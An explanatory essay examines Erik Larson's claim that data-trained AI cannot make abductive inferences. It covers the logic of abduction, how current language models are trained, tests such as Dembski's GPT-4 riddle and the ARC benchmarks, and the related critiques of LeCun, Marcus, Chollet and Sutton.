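# Whether AI can get jokes, make discoveries and keep track of the world: the critics' case and the evidence

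## The claim and the terms it uses

In 2021, the American computer scientist Erik Larson argued that nobody can get a joke, discover a new vaccine, solve a murder or keep up with events in the world "without some inference capability". Inference means drawing a conclusion from what one already knows and what one observes. Larson held that the artificial intelligence (AI) of the day lacked the kind of inference these tasks require, and that its methods, which rely on learning from large amounts of data, would never supply it. Since then, developers have added several new methods, and researchers have tried AI on all four tasks.

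The sentence about jokes and vaccines appears in Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), a report on a talk Larson gave in November 2021 at COSM, a technology conference. The report draws on both the talk and his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 2021), and it is unclear which of them the sentence comes from. According to the report, Larson studied the philosophy of computer science for a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. He also founded two start-ups with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to a speaker's biography, COSM's *Erik Larson*.

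Mind Matters had a stake in the message. It is an outlet of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that also promotes intelligent design, and its *About* page declares a perspective that values the unique capabilities of human beings. Larson's own argument, which criticizes how people are pursuing general intelligence, does not depend on that perspective. In an interview with Mind Matters, *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), he disclaimed any strong view about what a mind is. In another interview, Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth*, he said that since nature has produced general intelligence, people should eventually manage it too.

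The sentence is hard to dispute as it stands. Philosophers and psychologists largely agree that people reason from observations to explanations all the time, according to Igor Douven's *Abduction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011, revised 2025). Douven's examples cover most of Larson's list. Listeners work out what a speaker meant by asking what would best explain the remark, and many jokes depend on this. Scientists and physicians look for the hypothesis that best accounts for their findings. Someone who comes downstairs to find breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton concludes, much as a detective would, that a housemate had a midnight snack. Even trust in a news report may rest on such an inference, because the best explanation of the report is usually that the reporter has good grounds for it.

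Larson's thesis depends on the further premise that a system trained on data cannot make such inferences, and almost all of the disagreement is about that premise. Some of it is about performance, which tests can settle, at least in principle, by checking whether the system finds the killer. There is also disagreement about how the system produces its answers. Floridi (2025), for example, questions whether a model that works by completing text is reasoning towards explanations at all, however much its output looks that way.

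### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually sort inference into three types. A wet street can illustrate all of them:

- Deduction: the street-cleaning truck wets every street it drives down, and it drove down this one this morning, so it wetted this street. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be.
- Induction: the street has been wet on 48 of the last 50 Tuesday mornings, and tomorrow is Tuesday, so the street will probably be wet tomorrow. The conclusion rests on observed frequencies alone. Nobody needs any idea of why the street gets wet.
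- Abduction: the street is wet, but the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry. A cleaning truck is standing at the corner. So the truck probably wetted the street. The conclusion rests on what would explain the observations.

The abductive example comes from TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of Larson's book, and shows how easily a new fact can overturn an explanation. If a neighbor mentions that a water main burst an hour ago, the truck is no longer the obvious explanation, although everything the observer saw is still true. New facts can overturn inductive conclusions too, but a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added.

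Induction and abduction are harder to keep apart than the examples suggest. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, compares the types of inference on three logical properties and finds induction and abduction identical on all of them. For example, both reach conclusions that go beyond the premises and that new information can overturn. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special case of abduction; other writers have treated abduction as a kind of induction, and some express the quality of an explanation directly in probabilities. The same evidence can also support either kind of inference. An observer who has seen 48 wet Tuesdays may expect a 49th (induction) or conclude that the city sends a truck on Tuesdays (abduction).

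This matters for Larson's argument because he classes machine learning as induction and holds that no amount of induction becomes abduction. If the two are not clearly distinct, classing machine learning as induction is not enough to establish what a trained system cannot do.

### Coming up with an explanation and choosing one

The word "abduction" has a second ambiguity, which causes more trouble in practice. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term, mostly used it to mean forming new hypotheses. Modern philosophers mostly use it to mean justifying a hypothesis as the best explanation available. Salimi and colleagues treat these as two stages: hypothesis generation, which produces candidate explanations that nobody has supplied, and hypothesis selection, which picks the best from a set of candidates.

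The textbook rule for selection is to infer, from candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, the one that best explains the evidence E. "Best" here usually means some balance of simplicity, generality and fit with what people already know, but philosophers have not agreed on an account of that balance. The rule also assumes that the list of candidates already exists. Someone who thinks only of rain and a burst pipe may choose sensibly between them and still be wrong, because the truck was not on the list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described the danger as believing "the best of a bad lot".

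Peirce's own formula does not produce the list either. Its premises are that a surprising fact C is observed and that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and its conclusion is that there is reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts. Whoever applies the formula must therefore have thought of A beforehand. Peirce named the step that introduces new ideas but did not give a procedure for it.

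Larson is mainly concerned with that step. In the Mind Matters interview he equated abduction with hypothesis generation and said that nobody had any idea how to program it. TechTalks quotes a passage from his book saying that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" which hypotheses seem plausible. A test that supplies the possibilities does not address this claim, yet Salimi and colleagues report that choosing among given hypotheses is the most common format for benchmarks (standard test sets) of abduction. In a version of one benchmark, ART, the model reads two observations from an everyday story and picks the hypothesis that best connects them. In another, UNcommonsense, the model has to explain an unlikely outcome in free text, which is closer to what Larson had in mind. In the same way, a reader of a detective story with five named suspects mainly has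 to choose among them, whereas investigators with a body and no suspects must first generate hypotheses.

The difference may also explain some of the conflicting results in this field. Salimi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which abduction was the easiest of the three types of inference for language models, and a 2025 study in which models struggled with abduction but did well at deduction. They link the conflict to researchers testing different things under one name.

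Generation comes in degrees. Salimi and colleagues describe a range from recognizing a familiar pattern to putting together an entirely new theory. Guessing that a truck wetted the street is near the familiar end for anyone who has seen such trucks. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier went further when they explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by an undiscovered eighth planet, Neptune, though a planet was a familiar kind of thing. A critic who dismisses a model's hypothesis as mere retrieval therefore needs a standard that does not also rule out most human guesses. Nor does explaining wet streets well show that a model could have thought of Neptune.

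### How developers build a current system

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, that change during training. Developers now build general-purpose systems in several stages, only the first of which was in wide use when Larson wrote his book.

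That first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. Formally, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training maximizes the average over the texts of

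Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability that the network gives it after reading everything before it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Its product, the base model, continues text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a model of this kind. Larson discussed it in the Mind Matters interview as number crunching that now and then produced a whole paragraph without gibberish, and with no understanding behind it.

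A base model has taken in a great deal of information but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good responses. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers adjust the language model's weights to favor answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning means adjusting a system's behavior according to rewards, and this version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers had tried using human feedback this way on narrower tasks, such as summarizing, before 2021. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the paper that applied the method to following instructions in general. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) still cites that paper.

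The next stage replaces human taste with a check that a program can run. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, often many times. The program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts the "learned judge" of preference training with this use of a program as judge. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) credits three projects from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeekMath, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, with showing that rewards based on such checks bring strong gains in reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning is much older, and programs that play Go and StarCraft had used it years before Larson's book, but its large-scale use on language models with checkable answers came later.

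This stage is relevant to the criticism that AI only learns from prior examples. The reward depends on whether an attempt works, so the model can learn from a solution that no person wrote down. How much this adds is debatable. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens the model's existing abilities without expanding them, but he used modest models on one or a few graphics processors, and his results may not hold for the largest systems.

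Training on checkable tasks also produced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early example o1, released in September 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The written steps, at least, look like generation followed by selection. However, this is a single example chosen to make a point, and the riddle has a known answer.

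Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a store of notes or a program that runs code. The model becomes an agent when software lets it plan, act and read the results in a loop. Early work on language models that use tools, such as ReAct and Toolformer, dates from 2022 and 2023. Tools matter most for the last item on Larson's list. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends, and inference alone cannot supply this morning's news, so the model needs a browser or some other source of current information.

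Larson has not treated these additions as a fundamental change. The publisher's blurb for *Augmented Human Intelligence*, a book by Larson and Ng, still describes most leading models as relying on "statistical induction at scale".

### Scaling and contamination

Many of Larson's objections are to the scaling paradigm rather than to any one system. This paradigm is the view that larger models, more data and more computing power, applied to general learning methods, will yield general intelligence. TechTalks associates this view with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who advises researchers to stick to methods that improve as data and computation grow, namely learning and search. Larson called the scaling up of data-driven AI "fundamentally flawed as a model for intelligence".

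The meaning of "scaling" has changed since then. For years developers got most of their gains by enlarging the model and its pre-training. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements were coming increasingly from later training and from extra computing power used while the model works on an answer. A critic who predicted in 2021 that larger pre-training runs would not be enough could therefore be right about pre-training but wrong about learning from data. No single task can settle whether the paradigm succeeds or fails, since a system might explain jokes well and still be far from general intelligence.

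Any test of these claims has to deal with contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Contamination inflates scores, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the reasons why common evaluations give limited insight into real-world performance. It is especially damaging to tests of inference, because recall and reasoning can produce the same words. A model that names the murderer in a famous detective story may have worked through the clues, or it may have read one of the many web pages that give the ending away. An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test. Researchers guard against both problems by writing new questions, keeping them private or using events that took place after the training data ends. Problems that nobody has yet solved offer the best protection, because their answers cannot be in the training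 data or online.

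## Erik Larson's argument that machine learning lacks abduction

Larson's book makes a narrower claim than its subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, suggests. He calls the future of human-level AI a "scientific unknown". The myth of the title is that such AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it, according to passages from the book in KHIT Blog's *Yikes! I've been Peirced! I've been abducted!* (2021). His case against the current path runs roughly like this:

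1. Open-ended tasks, such as reading a newspaper or holding a conversation, require abduction.
2. Abduction is formally distinct from deduction and induction.
3. No combination of deduction and induction yields abduction.
4. Machine learning is induction.
5. So more data and computing power will not give machine learning what open-ended tasks require.

A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives a simpler version of the argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence. But nobody programs a neural network's abilities line by line, so training might produce abduction even if nobody knows how to program it. Larson needs his claims about induction to rule this out.

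### His reasons for the premises

Larson's main evidence that open-ended tasks need abduction comes from language. People constantly guess at what a speaker means, and he traces the guesses a reader makes even in a dull story about a man buying groceries. William Hasselberger's 2021 review in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, reports that Larson follows Peirce in treating ordinary perception as abductive too, so that seeing an azalea as an azalea is a guess from raw sensation.

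I think this breadth hurts the argument.

 

In his interview with Mind Matters, Larson credited large data sets with the advances in image recognition. If recognizing an azalea takes abduction, an inductive method has already done at least one task that requires it. He could answer that labeling a picture correctly is not the same as seeing a flower, but the dispute would then be about what happens inside the program rather than which tasks it can do. The Independent Institute review makes the related complaint that Larson uses "abduction" as a catch-all for human intelligence.

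For the formal distinction he relies on Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. As nLab's *abductive reasoning* sets out the example, it uses the same three statements in different orders:

| Inference | Given | Given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the bag is white | This handful came out of the bag | This handful is white |
| Induction | This handful came out of the bag | This handful is white | Every bean in the bag is white |
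| Abduction | This handful is white | Every bean in the bag is white | This handful came out of the bag |

Larson told TechTalks that two of the three types of inference "can't be combined to get a third" because none of them reduces to another. He applies this to hybrid systems such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to two families of programs whose designers thought they had captured abduction.

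One attempt to automate abduction is abductive logic programming, from the 1980s and 1990s. A programmer writes rules and lists the facts that the program may assume. For example, the rules might say that rain wets the street and the sidewalk, while a cleaning truck wets only the street. Given a wet street and a dry sidewalk, the program works backwards to an assumption that would produce both, and concludes that a cleaning truck passed. Larson regards this as deduction under another name.

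The other is the Bayesian network, which stores possible causes and effects together with their probabilities. Suppose that a truck cleans the street on 10% of mornings, that a pipe bursts independently on 1%, and that either event always wets the street. On a morning without rain, the chance of a wet street is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109. If the street is wet, the probability that the truck came is 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%. Larson classes such networks as a variant of induction, and in his book he dismisses attempts of this kind as "abduction in name only".

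The labels are debatable, since estimating the 10% from past mornings is induction, but getting from there to 92% is deduction. Larson's complaint works better as a point about hypothesis generation. Both programs choose among causes that a person has listed, so neither will suggest a leaking paddling pool unless someone has entered it. The complaint does not apply to language models, which are not given a list of causes and can write down any hypothesis that words can express. Testing is needed to find out whether they write down good ones.

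The remaining premise is that machine learning is induction. Larson's standard example is an observer who sees only white swans, concludes that all swans are white, and is proved wrong when a black one turns up in Australia. He told Mind Matters that a film recommender generalizes from past viewing in the same way, so anything new is a major problem for it. He told TechTalks that with data-driven methods "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", and that people routinely draw conclusions that are not in the data.

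He also argues that induction cannot start without abduction, because an observer needs some prior idea of what a swan is and which regularities are worth noticing. "All swans have beaks" has as much support as "all swans are white", but it tells us less, because all birds have beaks. So when a learning system succeeds, Larson looks for the people who supplied the framework. DeepMind wrote that a version of its Go program AlphaGo had mastered the game "without human knowledge". Larson, following the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, objected that engineers had built in the rules and Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible continuations of a game. In his terms, the engineers did the abduction. His objection to DeepMind's wording is fair, but people design every AI system, so by this reasoning nothing a system did could count as its own inference.

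### Peirce and the detectives

Peirce's formula for abduction is easiest to see in a detective story, and Larson's most colorful example is Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". Two women are dead. The killer has left money in plain sight and forced one body up a chimney, and witnesses report a voice that seemed to speak a foreign language. The police are baffled. Poe's detective, Dupin, guesses that the killer was an orangutan. In Peirce's form, the reasoning is:

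- The strength, the abandoned money and the strange voice are surprising.
- If an orangutan had done it, they would be unsurprising.
- So there is reason to suspect an orangutan.

The police fail because every suspect they consider is human. The formula does not explain how Dupin came to think of an ape, which is the gap Frankfurt pointed out. The story does not explain it either. Poe knew who the killer was before he planted the clues, so he could make Dupin's guess correct.

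A review in the Australian magazine Inside Story likens Larson's abduction to the detective work or guesswork of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes. Holmes calls his method deduction, but when he infers a stranger's history from a tan and a stiff arm, his conclusion could be false even though everything he observed is true. Larson argues that ordinary people make such inferences all day. He treats facts as clues and common sense as the ability to guess what they indicate.

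According to Larson, Peirce called this knack instinct because he had no other explanation for it. Peirce also made abduction part of a larger procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction evaluates the hypothesis by how many of them hold up. Frankfurt considered whether Peirce might have meant abduction as a filter that picks out the hypotheses worth testing, but he rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any fact and all of them would pass. Douven replies that only a handful of those might explain the fact satisfactorily.

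William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent advocate of intelligent design, thought this abundance of hypotheses was the heart of Larson's case. In *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, Dembski (2021) imagined documents missing from a safe deposit box. They may have been taken by a corrupt bank official, a relative, space aliens, or the owner, who has since lost his memory. Further evidence rules out some candidates and suggests new ones. The bank official is a more relevant suspect than the local zookeeper, but Dembski wrote that we have no clue how to program relevance, and so no clue how to program abduction.

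In *AI and abduction*, a thread on a mailing list for Peirce scholars, one contributor has no doubt that deep learning makes abductions, most of them trivial and error-prone like our own. On this view, language models lack the rest of Peirce's procedure, because they cannot identify which of their claims are guesses and do not test them. This is a more modest criticism than Larson's, and the problem is easier to fix by giving a model tools.

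### Does the logic rule out a learned system?

Even if the three kinds of inference are distinct, it does not follow that a system trained by induction can only perform induction. A network that learns addition from examples is trained inductively, since it generalizes from sums it has seen. But if it has learned the procedure, it can add 3,812 and 4,977, which it has never seen together, and get 8,789, which follows necessarily from the rules of arithmetic. Inductive training would then have produced a system that computes a deductive result, even though deduction does not reduce to induction. Larson therefore needs a separate reason why inductive training could not do the same for abduction.

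Evolution raises the same difficulty. Natural selection does not form hypotheses, yet it produced animals that do, so a process need not make an inference itself to build something that does.

"Machine learning is induction" is therefore ambiguous. It is a reasonable description of training, at least of pre-training. Applied to how the trained network answers a new question, it is a claim about the network's internal workings, which the training method does not establish. "The inferences have to be in the data" is also ambiguous. If it means that the data must already contain the particular conclusion, the addition example is a counterexample. If it means that the data must contain enough examples of good explanation for a system to learn how to explain, it may be true, but human writing is full of people explaining things.

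Larson's best answer would be that addition has a fixed rule for the network to find, whereas nobody has found a rule for relevance. That may be right, but it turns a logical argument into a prediction about what a network can learn from training. Hasselberger, also a skeptic of machine intelligence, described in The New Atlantis in 2021 how that prediction might fail. He noted that reading a situation correctly or resolving an ambiguous remark still has a well-defined goal, which an algorithm could be trained to meet. His broader objection was that machines do not care about anything and so cannot fully grasp love, guilt or betrayal. The Independent Institute's reviewer also noted that Larson never shows that abduction is impossible for a machine, and suggested "Why Computers Don't Think the Way We Do" as a better subtitle.

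### What the argument predicts

The argument is more useful than its logic, because it tells us what to expect. The book and Larson's interviews from 2021 imply at least these predictions:

- **Conversation.** A system cannot have "ingested a million prior conversations to figure out what to say next". Larson said flatly that this would not work.
- **Reading.** Existing methods will not yield the inferences needed to read a newspaper. The book calls machine reading comprehension "pitiful", and Dembski's review adds that machines do no better than chance on certain pronoun puzzles, although systems had passed 90% on them by 2019, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) record.
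- **Long writing.** GPT-3 is "never going to write a novel". It is unclear whether he meant only that model or all of its kind.
- **Novelty.** Inductive systems will fail on exceptions and on anything unlike their training data.
- **Discovery.** A data-driven system will entrench the reigning theory. Astronomers before Copernicus had centuries of data that fitted an Earth-centered model, and Copernicus's first model predicted less well. Larson thinks AI would have spent its time improving the wrong one.
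- **Progress.** Success on narrow tasks brings general intelligence "not one step closer", and search and learning will not scale into common sense without a revolution in how people think about inference.

Larson's prediction about conversation failed first, which he accepted in October 2023. Of his other predictions, the one about a novel is easier to check, because people can see whether the novel exists even if they argue about whether it is good. "Not one step closer" is harder to check because it depends on what counts as a step.

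### Dembski changes his mind

In 2021 Dembski called Larson's case devastating, and he later recalled thinking it ironclad. He had believed that AI would never be capable of inference to the best explanation. In September 2023 he gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, two explanations and asked it to choose the better one. It did well, but colleagues told him that it had only selected from the explanations he supplied. The next day he gave it an open-ended problem, which *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence* (Dembski, 2023) reproduces in full.

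Dembski asked the model to make sense of a story in which Fred, a concert pianist, is playing in his friend Joe's bar when he suddenly has to stop. The customers are bemused. Joe puts a gun to Fred's temple. Fred is startled, thanks him and goes on playing, and nobody thinks anything of it.

GPT-4 suggested that Fred had a rare condition that made him freeze, that a jolt of fear could release him, and that Joe and the regulars all knew this. When Dembski asked whether the word "hiccups" made for a better explanation, GPT-4 answered that it did and cited the folk remedy of curing hiccups with a fright. Google's Bard did badly on the same prompts. Even after the hint, it responded by questioning why Joe would think a gun was the best way to help, and it did no better when Dembski tried again in October.

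Dembski was persuaded, mainly because he had supplied no explanations in advance and GPT-4 had still come close. GPT-4 did not mention hiccups until Dembski did, so its second answer shows only that it could recognize a good explanation. Its first answer is better evidence that it could generate one. That answer was wrong about the illness but right that the gun was a remedy, that it worked by fright and that the locals knew. GPT-4 may have seen a version of the story in training, because it resembles an old riddle in which a man asks a bartender for water, the bartender points a gun at him and the man says thank you. But if GPT-4 had simply retrieved the riddle, it should have said "hiccups" straight away.

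One story can refute the claim that no such system will ever produce a sensible explanation without a list to choose from, though it cannot establish a general ability. Dembski had held something close to that claim. A colleague suggested that GPT-4 might be weighing a vast stock of hypotheses in a roughly Bayesian way, as a chess program wins by brute force. Dembski, departing from his original position, agreed that people might still be the more impressive reasoners because they manage with so much less information.

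### Larson after ChatGPT

In a talk on October 4, 2023, Larson said that ChatGPT had surprised him by overcoming language problems that he had predicted in his book would not be solved soon, according to Horgan's summary in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023).

If conversation requires abduction and machine learning cannot supply it, ChatGPT should not have been able to converse. Either conversation needs less abduction than Larson thought, or machine learning can supply more. Larson raised the first possibility himself, asking whether enough data and computing power might simulate intelligence without the world knowledge he had assumed was necessary. He answered that the knowledge is still necessary, but his objection had shifted from what the system could not do to how unpredictably it failed. ChatGPT invented causal links between unrelated events, and nobody could predict which questions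 would make it do so. He called this flaw fatal and said the technology was probably a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

By 2026 he had two further arguments. Larson (2026) argues in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, dated April 6, that language models lack grounding, meaning a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Text records other people's contact with the world, so a model's contact is "inherited, not achieved". He expects models to perform worse on slightly unusual physical situations, such as a container with a nonstandard opening. This objection does not depend on abduction, because a system could be excellent at forming hypotheses and still lack grounding.

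Larson's other argument, made a week later in *5 More Mistakes About AI*, is that a good score on a particular task does not justify inferring general intelligence. He argues that the several well-known benchmarks he discusses are all closed worlds, with problems and scoring rules fixed in advance. They include MMLU (exam-style questions), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and ARC (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples). Scores on ARC rose as researchers optimized for it, he says, but the systems did not acquire common sense. He adds that psychologists who use IQ tests at least assume a common factor behind the scores, whereas AI researchers have not agreed on what their tests measure.

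He is right about that. But most of his predictions from 2021 were about particular abilities, and checking whether a system has understood a newspaper article does not require a theory of intelligence. He also treats evidence unevenly, since he counted poor reading comprehension in favor of his thesis in 2021 but does not count good scores against it in 2026. This is partly defensible, because failing a necessary test shows that something is missing, while passing it does not show that everything is there. Still, he chose language tasks because he thought they required abduction, so success on them should be some evidence against his thesis. His objection to fixed answers also has little force against a system that solves a previously unsolved problem.

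The same essay contains a reason to be careful with in-principle objections to machine learning. Larson writes that researchers knew for decades that training a neural network could settle on a mediocre solution. Nobody found a general theoretical fix, but the problem mostly stopped mattering once networks were large enough, because large networks have many acceptable solutions and training reliably finds one.

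In *After AI* (July 2026), Larson concedes that an Anthropic model "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had posed in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* as notorious challenges for AI. He says Anthropic had used the book as training material, and he is part of a class action against the company. The model's answers are weaker evidence of inference than they seem, because a model trained on the book was also trained on his discussion of the questions. He does not list the questions or the answers. Even so, he calls the advance in natural language processing, his own field, a "quantum jump", and attributes it to enormous computing power and to attention, a technique that lets a model relate all the words in a passage to one another at once.

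Larson is disappointed that "we didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves", including how people solve problems or where their intelligence comes from. That may be true, and it would matter a great deal to a cognitive scientist. But it is no defense of his original argument that data and computing power would not be enough for open-ended language. Larson does not say which of his premises he would now give up.

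His next book might. *Augmented Human Intelligence*, by Larson and Ng, does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026. An early bookseller listing gave its publication date as October 27, 2026. In July Larson expected it in January, and another bookseller now lists it for May 11, 2027.

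## Other critics: no world model, weak generalization, no learning on the job

Larson's argument depends on how one classifies inferences. Several better-known critics instead name a mechanism that they think current systems lack. This makes their claims easier to test, and some of them have made forecasts with dates.

### LeCun: text leaves out the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that predicting text cannot teach a system how the physical world behaves. People rarely write down what everybody already knows. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He believed that no text explained this and that no language model, however large, would learn it from text.

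He also compares the amount of data a child gets with the amount a language model gets. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so that is 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what the eye takes in is redundant, so bytes are a crude measure of what a child could learn from it.

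He also argues that writing one token at a time makes long answers likely to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that errors are independent and permanent. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The algebra is correct, but errors are not permanent in a model that can go back over its work. In a 2025 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described reasoning models from OpenAI and Google correcting themselves when a line of thought wasn't working.

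LeCun's alternative, which he set out in a 2022 position paper, is a world model learned largely from sensory data such as video. One network turns an observation into a compact state s. A second network predicts the next state from the current one and an action a:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

During training, the system compares this prediction with the encoded version of what happened next. Because it compares compact states rather than pixels, it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree flutters. To act, it searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome.

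If LeCun is right, language models should do well where text contains all the relevant information, as in puns and much of mathematics. They should do worse at slapstick, experiments with real apparatus, and tracking physical events, such as what happens to the coffee when someone tips a tray. GPT-4 could answer his table example in 2023, which weakens it as evidence. But by then LeCun had put the answer into text himself, much as Larson had with his language questions, so unpublished variants are a better test.

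### Marcus and Chollet: weak away from the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the problem is how neural networks generalize. They do well on inputs that resemble their training data and poorly on others. In his early work, he trained a basic network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because the part of the network that produces the last digit had been trained only to output 0. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input. Marcus concluded that a system needs symbols, meaning variables that can hold any value and operations that work on every value.

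Modern networks are built differently, and this failure does not carry over directly. Language models can also write and run programs, which do operate on variables. That may refute Marcus, or it may mean that developers have taken his advice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also worries about generalization. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

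If this diagnosis is right, a model should be able to explain a familiar kind of joke, such as one about lawyers, but miss a joke of a new kind. It should combine known results but fail to replace the framework they belong to, and it should misread events that have no precedent. Larson makes similar predictions about novelty, but he also claims that logic guarantees them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, turned the complaint into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or built-in rules. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Simplified, his formula is an average over many tasks of

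generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it has encountered since, and generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond both. If one player learns a new game in ten minutes and another needs ten million practice games to play it equally well, the first is more intelligent by this measure, although their skill is now the same.

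Chollet's ARC puzzles apply the idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver in small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal.

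AI systems have now largely solved the grid puzzles. On the first version, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Competition entries run without internet access.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the surrounding software lets a model remember. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and the others come from Faisal.

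| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this change alone had tripled GPT-5.6's score. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms. The higher scores are arguably a fairer comparison with people, who remember their thinking between moves.

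ARC Prize also counts actions on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. A competition entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) worked similarly. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses for later use. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and the entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This way of learning a game looks a lot like Peirce's cycle of guessing, deriving consequences and checking them.

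These results are strong evidence against the claim that trained networks fail whenever a task is new. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula also accounts for a system's prior knowledge and training. A model that learns a game in fewer moves than a person has still read more text than anyone could in many lifetimes, and its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. The games are also very small and have simple rules. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of the ability to create new ideas.

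### Sutton and Patel: models stop learning when people start using them

Richard Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end, although advocates of scaling often quote his advice to rely on methods that improve with computation. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that these models lack a world model because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that a deployed model gets no feedback on which reply was right and does not change when something unexpected happens.

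Patel objected that models do adjust within a session, for example by dropping a bad approach to a mathematics problem. He added that a model with a gold medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

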